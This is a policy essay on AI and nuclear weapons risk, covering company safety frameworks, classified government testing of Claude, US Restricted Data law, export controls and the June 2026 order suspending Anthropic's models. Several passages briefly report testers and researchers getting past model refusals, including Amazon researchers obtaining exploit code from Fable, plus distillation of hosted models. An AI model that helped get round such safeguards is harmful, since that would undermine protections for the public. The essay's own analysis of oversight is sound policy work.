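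Anthropic says it prefers to concentrate on a few risks. It looks for risks that are both very harmful and likely, and to which AI adds something that other technologies don't. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have historically been rare, unless there is reason to think AI will change that. Nuclear terrorism meets these criteria poorly, because a model can't supply the nuclear material and no group has ever carried out such an attack.

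That reasoning is weaker for a government that already has material, which is the kind of user likely to gain most from AI. The *Risk Report* states that Anthropic's stronger safeguards are not designed to withstand state programmes that specifically target the company, and no private company could easily promise to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A safeguard could therefore work as intended and still do little to reduce the more serious nuclear risk.

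OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the other two leading companies, treat nuclear risk differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classed nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for further research, rather than as one of its "tracked" categories, which have formal thresholds and required safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework kept a formal threshold covering nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Both companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

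Google DeepMind's combined threshold may involve little nuclear testing, even though its approach looks the strictest of the three on paper. A model could cross the threshold because of its biological abilities alone, and the company would then apply the safeguards without having learned whether the model could help with nuclear weapons. A company that leaves nuclear weapons out of its framework may also still be checking for nuclear risks. Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in separate documents, and its classifier may still be running.

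### What outsiders cannot check

There are good reasons to keep detailed results secret when testing AI models on nuclear weapons questions. If NNSA published a question and said that the model had answered it correctly, it would confirm a fact about nuclear weapons to every reader. A weapons designer could also use a list of wrong answers to rule out ideas. Details of how testers got past a model's refusals could help others do the same.

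As a result, outsiders don't know whether Claude gave NNSA's testers any help beyond what was in textbooks. They also can't judge whether the indicators are good, how difficult the test prompts were, or how the classifier performs on real traffic. Even the two partners each lacked some information, because Anthropic couldn't see the classified facts and NNSA couldn't see the users' conversations.

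Companies can publish detailed results about dangerous subjects, as Anthropic has done for biology. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In a related exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of teams that included plant disease specialists from those of teams that did not. A similar exercise on nuclear weapons would be a far better guide to the risk than the classifier's accuracy, but its results would almost certainly be classified.

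Secrecy law explains only some of the gaps. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in an earlier Anthropic system card, partly because those results depended on the company's internal methods (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Khlaaf similarly said of Anthropic's security tools that withholding a model prevents experts from checking the company's claims (the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*).

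Without giving away weapon secrets, Anthropic and NNSA could publish which models NNSA has tested and when, how many conversations the classifier flags each month, and how many of those turn out to be harmless. NNSA could also let a panel of independent scientists with security clearances read the full test results and state publicly whether they agree with the agency's conclusions.

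## Does secrecy law cover a weapon design written by a machine?

US secrecy law probably covers a nuclear weapon design written by a machine, because it protects information about weapon design regardless of who or what produces it. It is much less clear whether anybody would break the law if a chatbot wrote one, because the offences apply to people and organisations and depend on what the accused intended, knew or had reason to believe.

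### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default. It puts the whole subject into a category called Restricted Data, which stays secret until the government releases it, whereas most government information is open until an official decides to make it secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. It also includes data on producing "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using that material to generate energy.

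Lawyers call such information "born secret". Its creator need not work for the government or have seen a classified document, so a student who worked out an unpublished weapon design at home would have created Restricted Data. The definition does not require a human author. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a paper by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that the doctrine could therefore apply to what AI models write, and sometimes to the models themselves.

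Restricted Data is a narrower category in practice than its definition suggests. The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), presume that it includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives but not basic physics, mathematics and engineering, so a chatbot can explain nuclear fission to a student. Officials may not add new information to the category if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

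If somebody publishes Restricted Data without permission, it remains Restricted Data, so a model could learn Restricted Data from an ordinary website.

The law is fairly simple inside the weapons laboratories. A design that AI proposes on a classified computer belongs to the government, and the department presumes that such new information is secret until its classification office decides otherwise. Staff can keep unreviewed drafts as working papers for up to 180 days if the drafts stay within the group that wrote them. After that, a trained reviewer must examine them. An AI agent that writes up thousands of candidate designs could greatly increase the reviewers' workload.

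### What the Act punishes

The main offence is communicating Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, someone who does so intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person lacked that intent but had "reason to believe" that the data would be used for either purpose. Attempts and conspiracies are also offences.

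Acquiring Restricted Data, or destroying or altering documents that contain it, is an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A separate offence covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly pass the data to someone not authorised to receive it, even if they mean no harm. The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500.

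The offence for insiders applies only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the information was Restricted Data. The text of the main offence doesn't include this requirement. Read literally, it could apply to someone who had no idea that the information was secret, as long as they had reason to expect a harmful use. A court might well require that knowledge anyway, because judges are reluctant to imprison people who didn't know the facts that made their conduct criminal.

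The government can also act before anyone communicates anything. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction if the Energy Department judges that a person "is about to" violate the Act. The same power covers violations of the department's regulations, which may matter more for AI than the criminal offences do.

### The Progressive case

Only one court has ruled on whether the government may use the Act to stop a publication. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. His information came from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. On February 27 the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details.

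Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The editors refused, and on March 8 the government sued.

The government accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. The editors replied that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that the constitutional protection of free speech did not allow the government to use conjecture to justify banning an article.

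In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. He found that Morland's article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill, since somebody had to ask the right questions and separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and talented scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. This is close to the present argument that AI would most help people who already have most of what they need.

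He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument is powerful, but a government could use it to justify banning almost anything with a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

Warren tried to avoid a ruling by offering to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media. The magazine's lawyer told him that its editors would not negotiate over press freedom, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). On March 26 Warren issued a preliminary injunction that would have blocked the technical passages until a full trial.

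The trial never took place. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter about the hydrogen bomb that covered similar ground, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive published the article in November.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. But the precedent is weak. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed this one. Warren decided only that the government was likely to win, and he relied on written statements from experts who disagreed with one another. Other judges might consult the opinion mainly for lack of anything else.

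Warren's opinion and the department's rules both support the idea that public facts can become secret in combination. The rules allow reviewers to classify a statement that joins two or more unclassified facts in a revealing way. They also allow officials to classify a large collection of harmless items if its selection or completeness adds enough value. Language models are good at gathering and combining scattered facts, so they may be more likely to trigger this part of the law than any other.

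### Secrets that the government did not create

Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary may classify information that private people or companies produce without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly without revealing the details. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department adopted this rule in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

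In 2001 the Secretary used the power on parts of SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium (Department of Energy, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, 2001). The owners did not object. A department official later told the Federation of American Scientists that he knew of at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers.

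The procedure is poorly suited to AI-generated designs. SILEX was a known process with a cooperative owner, but a chatbot's answer might exist only in one user's conversation. The Secretary cannot sign a decision about a document that nobody in the government has seen.

It also raises a doubt about the phrase "born secret". If private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs, then a company's model could write a new weapon design that was not yet legally secret. The government would probably reply that the Act's definition has no exception for private work. Its argument would be stronger if the design matched one already in its files, because it could say that the information was already secret and the model had only reproduced it.

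These rules may not last in their present form. In 2026 the department tried to add conditional expiry dates to many of its regulations, including these, through a fast-track procedure. It then withdrew that attempt and proposed almost identical provisions through the ordinary process (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). If the rules expired, the Act would still apply, but private companies would be less sure how.

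### A chatbot that a company runs

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot about weapon design and the answer contains Restricted Data. The model cannot commit an offence, because the Act applies to persons, and the department's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and governments but not software. The company is the obvious candidate for liability, because it controls the model and its servers send the answer.

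Zhang and Henderson think that a court could well treat a chatbot's answer as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had put the answer together from public sources. Warren's ruling that publishing in a magazine counted gives them some support. But the editors of The Progressive had read Morland's article, whereas an AI company's staff would normally not have seen the chatbot's answer. The company could also argue that the user bypassed its safeguards to get the information. A court would probably still find that the company had transmitted the answer, and the case would then depend on what the company had reason to believe.

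Zhang and Henderson argue that this would not be hard to show. In their reading, Warren assumed that the editors had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. A court could treat an AI company the same way, especially one that had publicly warned, as Anthropic did in October 2024, that its models might soon help with such weapons.

This is the weakest step in the analysis. Warren recorded that officials had told the editors, by telephone and then in person, that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help foreign nations. The editors had therefore been warned about a specific text, whereas Anthropic's statement shows only that the company thought dangerous answers were possible. The Act requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, which is much more than a general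 worry that they might be.

Using such warnings as evidence would also penalise honesty, because a company that never looked for the danger would be safer in court than one that looked and published what it found.

The government's case would be much stronger if it had already warned the company. If officials had written that a certain kind of answer contained Restricted Data, the company could hardly plead ignorance the next time it gave one. The same might be true if the company's own classifier flagged a user who was plainly working on a weapon and the company let the conversation continue. A prosecution over one unnoticed answer would therefore probably fail, but the government would have a reasonable chance of getting an injunction ordering the company to block certain answers.

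The Act punishes a user for receiving Restricted Data only where there is intent, although Zhang and Henderson's summary suggests that having reason to believe it will cause harm is enough. A curious student who asked the question and got a secret answer would probably have committed no offence. If the student then sent the answer to a foreign embassy, the main offence would apply.

### A model that anyone can download

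Zhang and Henderson think the weights of an open-weight model might be Restricted Data if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. The wording of the law helps their argument, because the Act covers any document or information "incorporating" Restricted Data, and the department's rules apply to anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information.

One suggestion is that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret. This would be hard to apply, because what a model learns is usually spread across many weights, each of which also contributes to other answers. In practice, a court would have to restrict the whole model or none of it.

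Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a model might escape the label if its owner could stop it from revealing secrets, leaving only its outputs secret. This seems to confuse whether a model contains Restricted Data with whether its owner communicates that data to anyone. If the weights contain Restricted Data, they still contain it on a company's private servers, just as a classified report stays classified when somebody locks it in a safe. A filter on the model's outputs is relevant to whether the company communicates the data.

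A better distinction is between a model that has memorised a secret and one that could work it out. If a model learned a leaked design in training and can repeat it, it is reasonable to say that its weights contain the design. If it has only learned physics and programming very well, it has an ability rather than data. A talented physicist has the same ability, and few people would argue that the Act makes the physicist's brain Restricted Data. But outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of model they have, because both could give answers that look the same.

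Releasing the weights would count as communicating any secrets they contained. The developer's state of mind would again matter for a prosecution, and most developers would have no specific reason to expect harm. But whether or not they intend or expect harm, the department's rules in the eCFR require anyone who has material that "potentially contains" Restricted Data, and intends to release it publicly, to have the department review it first.

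Read literally, this rule could require a developer to submit an advanced open-weight model before releasing it. If the developer refused, the government could seek an injunction, because its power to do so covers breaches of regulations. The department does not appear to have used the rule this way, and "potentially" is a vague word to apply to a model that can discuss almost any subject. Still, the rule gives officials a better tool than the criminal offences if they use it before release, because they could not recall the copies afterwards.

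### An agent that works it out

An AI agent might start with public physics, run calculations and arrive at a design that no private person had written down before. The born-secret doctrine fits this case best, because it covers information even when someone discovers it independently. Under the rules on combining facts, the agent's notes could become secret when it combined two results that were harmless separately, possibly without the agent or its user noticing.

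But an agent that creates Restricted Data has not necessarily communicated it. If the agent runs on the user's own computer and saves the design there, no one else has received it. Messages between copies of the agent would not count as communication either, since the Act requires that the data reach an "individual or person". The user could still be guilty of acquiring the data if they intended to help a foreign nation or injure the United States. Without that intent, they would probably commit no offence until they shared the design.

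If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company sends the finished design to the user, so it is in the same position as the chatbot's owner. It may have more reason to be suspicious, though, because an agent that has spent days on a weapon leaves a much longer record than a single question does.

The Act is least able to stop the users who would worry governments most. A foreign government using a downloaded model in its own laboratory has little to fear from an American prosecutor. Secrecy law can discourage US companies from supplying help, but it has very little effect on a determined buyer abroad.

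### Would free speech law allow it?

American courts strongly presume that the government may not ban speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought The Progressive's case was different because the information was technical, the danger was greater and Congress had passed a specific law. Another court might disagree with him, or accept his reasoning for a hydrogen bomb article but not for a chatbot.

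Courts have also not settled whether AI output counts as protected speech. Software has no rights of its own, but the company and its users do, and the Supreme Court has recognised that people have an interest in receiving information as well as in expressing it. A court could therefore protect a chatbot's output by relying on its users' rights, without ruling on the legal status of the software.

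The objection is stronger against broad orders than narrow ones. Warren's injunction covered only certain technical passages, so the magazine could have published the rest of the article. An order to filter weapon designs out of a chatbot's answers could be similarly narrow. But a ban on releasing an open-weight model would also suppress its poetry, its medical advice and everything else it can write. To justify such a ban, the government would need strong evidence about that particular model, which a judge could not simply read as Warren could read the article.

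### How would anyone know that an answer was secret?

The law relies on somebody being able to recognise Restricted Data, but most people who test AI models have no security clearance. They may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct and secret, correct and already public, or nonsense. A tester worried about an answer has an obvious reason to ask a weapons expert.

People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that information they find in the open literature is accurate or classified, because the confirmation can do more damage than the original text.

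The Progressive case shows how hard it is to suppress a weapon design without confirming its value. The magazine asked the department to check Morland's article, and the department responded by suing. Judge Warren, who heard the case in federal court, then published findings that described the article as more accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. Anyone who later obtained a copy could take those findings as evidence of its accuracy.

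The top-secret tests of Claude that Axios reported partly avoid this problem, because nobody tells the public which answers were right. But a company that suddenly delayed a model after such a test would still give outsiders a clue.

A large company can make private arrangements with the government, but a small developer may not know whom to contact. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that any developer can use, with particular attention to open-weight models and AI that can do research by itself. The ATOMIC Act, a bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would partly meet these goals. It would have the Energy Department's laboratories test AI systems for nuclear risks before public release, according to KSL NewsRadio. A classified test would be far more useful than leaving each developer to guess what the government considers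 secret.

Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on later steps in building a weapon. This argument is weaker when the builder is a government that already has nuclear material, because few of those steps may be left to block.

### Does the Act override state AI laws?

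Several US states have tried to regulate AI, but the Atomic Energy Act may limit what they can do about nuclear risks. Federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. If Congress has taken over a whole subject, federal law can also override state laws on that subject that don't conflict, which lawyers call *field preemption*.

Zhang and Henderson's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable if their models supplied non-public information that led directly to mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They argue that the Act already controls nuclear information of this kind. They add that the Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws), so the federal government may already have exclusive authority.

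The text of the Act does not support that last point. The U.S. Code follows the offences involving Restricted Data with a provision that those sections "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", which looks very much like a savings clause for the sections that matter here. Congress may have been thinking mainly of other federal laws, such as those against espionage, and a court could decide that a state law on nuclear secrets was never "applicable". But the wording is not limited to federal laws, and it makes the case for field preemption considerably weaker than Zhang and Henderson suggest.

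A state law could conflict directly with federal secrecy law if it required companies to publish their nuclear test results or send them to state officials who lack clearances. A company might then have to choose between obeying the state and protecting Restricted Data, and federal law would prevail. A state law that made a company pay damages after a disaster would not force that choice.

The Act also does not cover chemical or biological weapons, so if a court relied on it to strike down the nuclear part of a law like SB 1047, the court would need another reason to strike down the rest.

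## Can export and access controls reach AI that helps with design?

Export controls can slow a foreign weapons programme that needs many advanced chips, because few companies make them and each one has to be shipped. Controls can also stop a US company from knowingly helping such a programme. They do very little about a model that anyone can download. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to withdraw a leading AI model worldwide within hours, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

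### What is there to control?

A foreign designer who wants help from AI needs computing power and a model, and probably simulation software and expert advice. Governments can try to control any of these.

| | Who holds it | How easily others can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few companies make them, and data centres own most of them | Very hard to copy, but possible to smuggle or rent |
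| Model weights | The developer, or anyone at all if the developer publishes them | Very easy for anyone who has the files |
| Specialised simulation software | Weapons laboratories hold the most sensitive codes, while ordinary engineering software is on sale worldwide | Easy to copy, but hard to use well without test results |
| Technical assistance | Experienced people | Slow to pass on, though AI can replace some of it |
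| Access to a hosted model | The company that runs the model | Nothing to copy, though users can share accounts or hide where they are |

Hosted access is the easiest to withdraw, because the company can close an account. But other developers can still copy a hosted model's abilities through *distillation*, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

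### Does a chatbot's answer count as help?

Three sets of US rules cover helping foreigners with nuclear or missile work. Their drafters had engineers and blueprints in mind, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

The Department of Energy's Part 810 rule (10 CFR Part 810) mainly covers nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may take part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly, without authorisation. Part 810 gives general permission for much ordinary civilian work with approved countries and requires specific permission for the rest. It counts instruction, training and consulting as assistance, so detailed advice from a chatbot on running an enrichment plant could plausibly qualify. But it exempts publicly available information, which is most of what a public model has learned. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a new solution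 that a model derives from public facts. Warhead design falls mostly under the law on Restricted Data.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations come closer to covering help with design. Under section 744.2, an exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, build or test a nuclear explosive. To apply this to a chatbot's answer, the government would have to show that the answer is an "item" and that sending it is an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks a model's outputs could arguably count as controlled "technology", because the term includes information necessary to develop or use controlled goods.

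Section 744.6 avoids much of that difficulty because it restricts Americans' activities as well as their exports. Without a licence, they may not support the design of nuclear explosives in most countries, and support includes performing a service they know may help. An AI company that kept serving a foreign customer it knew was designing a bomb would probably break this rule, whether or not a court considered its model's answers to be exports.

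Companies don't read most conversations, so the government would often struggle to prove they knew. But both sections let Commerce tell a company in writing that a particular transaction needs a licence. Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to Chinese buyers that it links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter about a suspected weapons programme's account would be a precise and fairly strong tool if the government could work out who was behind the account.

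The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations matter most for delivery vehicles. They require permission to send foreigners technical data on missiles or to help them design missiles. The regulations' control list also includes nuclear weapons, but they leave to the Energy Department whatever it already controls under the Atomic Energy Act. They exempt public information and general scientific principles.

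An American engineer who wrote guidance software for the missile group in Yemen would have needed a licence. No court appears to have decided whether a company whose model wrote the software would need one too. The government can seek civil penalties under the arms regulations without proving that the company knew what it was doing, so these regulations may be the easiest of the three sets of rules to use against a careless company.

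### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep other countries from simulating weapons by controlling their access to computers. In the early 1990s, supercomputers were rare and expensive, and the United States and Japan made most of them. Weapons laboratories were among the main users. The approaching Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave officials more reason to worry about these machines, because a country that stopped testing would depend more on calculation.

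Officials rated each computer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. In 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers. For the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell a machine rated above 2,000 to a military buyer, or above 7,000 to a civilian one.

In 1996, two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers from Silicon Graphics and IBM without the required licences. Russia's atomic energy minister revealed the purchases a few months later. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and was fined $8.5 million, but the laboratories already had the computers.

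Progress in ordinary computing weakened export limits on computers more than illegal sales did. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the US government classed it as a weapon. The government kept raising the threshold to avoid regulating office equipment, and by 2002 it stood at 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, 95 times the military limit of 1995. Buyers could also get around the limits by linking many cheap machines into a cluster. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective.

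The limits also mattered less for new nuclear states than their supporters often implied. In 1998 GAO reported the Energy Department's view that personal computers were good enough for the simple designs such a state was likely to attempt. Faster computers would help China more, because it already had a weapons programme and test results to compare with its simulations. Limits on computing power are therefore better suited to slowing advances by existing nuclear states than to preventing a first bomb.

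A threshold for AI could become outdated even faster, because chips improve and developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. But the most advanced chips are much harder to manufacture than a 1990s computer was to assemble, and only a few factories can make them. Chip controls may therefore last longer than the supercomputer limits did, as long as officials keep revising them and monitor who is buying.

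### Renting what you can't buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began using export controls to restrict advanced chips and supercomputer uses in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered large clusters of chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. One purpose of the rule was to keep malicious actors from using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

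In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also relaxed some of the older limits, saying it would consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The change covered chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent time on one in Malaysia, because the US Commerce Department had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. That changed in November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to a company with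 its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers will divert them.

A large amount means a combined score above 12 million. With chips scoring just under 21,000, a customer could reach that level by renting about:

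12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 chips

That is small for a company training a leading model, which may use tens of thousands of chips, but large for a design team that only wants to run a finished model, train surrogate models or do engineering calculations. The Livermore physicists of the 1960s produced a plausible weapon design with far less computing power than one modern chip has. The rule may therefore slow Chinese AI development without doing much to stop a weapons programme from using AI that already exists.

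### The order of June 12

The June 2026 action was different because it concerned the models themselves. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

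Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards on Fable, the public version of the model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Lutnick had written that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

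The stated reasons for the order did not include nuclear risk. Lutnick could have tried to invoke the rules on nuclear explosives, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, which fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians.

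It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review makes a similar argument about foreigners inside the United States. Under the regulations, an export to them requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights.

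Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that a skilled programmer can also work out source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good answer for ordinary users, but not for Anthropic employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein agrees that the weights are the clearest case for control, but says a control limited to them would not cover the public and might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

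On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1.

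The episode is strong evidence that a government can cut off a hosted model quickly, but much weaker evidence that doing so made anyone safer. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but members of both parties had the same doubt. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him.

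A similar order over nuclear risk would be harder to justify in public, because the evidence would probably be classified. It would also be poorly targeted if it again sorted people by nationality. A better order would cover particular customers or kinds of work, and the company would need to check the identity of anyone seeking the most sensitive help.

Congress may settle whether the Commerce Department can control foreigners' use of restricted technology over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power when the use could pose a serious risk to national security. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Its sponsors talked mostly about Chinese companies renting chips, though one warned against training AI models "to enable weapons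 of mass destruction", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the bill could also affect how Commerce treats access to AI models. Commerce's power over a model would still depend on whether that model was subject to export controls.

### Showing models to the government before release

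Ten days before the order, President Trump had told officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced AI models. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. The executive order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Lutnick's letter relied on other laws.

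The framework applies to "covered frontier models", and the only criterion for that label is skill in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A model that was unusually good at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order does not mention nuclear weapons or give the Energy Department a named role.

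This gap may matter less in practice, since the models that are best at one kind of technical work are often good at others. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security", which is broad enough to include nuclear weapons. But one company's promise is a fragile safeguard, and the government could simply have added this risk to the order.

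Outsiders can't easily tell how voluntary the system is. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says officials reportedly finished it in early August without making it public. A company that has seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government still lacks both a standard way to assess these risks and a proportionate remedy.

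### Agreements between governments

US rules are of limited use if a buyer can get the same help elsewhere, so governments coordinate their controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include the United States, Russia and China, keeps common lists of nuclear and dual-use goods. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime do the same for missiles and drones. China is not a member of the missile group but has said it follows some of the group's guidelines. Both groups decide by consensus and leave each member to write and enforce its own laws.

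Both groups' lists cover physical equipment and *intangible transfers*, such as an emailed design or advice given by phone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines technical assistance to include instruction, training and consulting. The missile list includes software specially designed to simulate or design the missiles it covers. A general AI model is not specially designed for either purpose, so the lists do not cover it, even if it can write such software on request. Both groups also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

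United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every member state. Governments must not help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must have effective export controls on related materials, which the resolution defines to include technology that could be used to design such weapons. In 2016 the Council encouraged governments to control intangible transfers as well. A government could reasonably conclude that it should stop AI companies from knowingly helping terrorists with weapons. But the resolution sets no standard for testing or filtering models. It also deals mainly with non-state groups, although a government with its own nuclear material probably has more to gain from AI than they do.

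The supplier groups could add specialised weapon-design models to their lists without much legal difficulty. Agreeing on a definition would be harder for general models, because the same model may help with both school physics problems and missile design. Members might more easily agree that companies should refuse certain kinds of help and report serious attempts to get it.

### Models that nobody can recall

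Any control on access to a hosted model is weaker if the user can download a comparable model instead. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and US officials cannot cut off access to a model once someone in Iran or North Korea has downloaded it.

US export law does little to control openly published models. The Commerce Department's regulations generally exclude software and information that anyone can freely obtain, so a model can fall outside them once its developer publishes it. Even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models. Congress could change this for American developers, but its law would not bind the Chinese developer Moonshot.

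The main argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. If testers discover a year later that a model substantially helps with weapon design, its developer can't fix the copies people already have. For a risk as serious as nuclear weapons, it seems reasonable to ask developers to test models before releasing them, and a delay would give governments time to secure nuclear material and improve detection.

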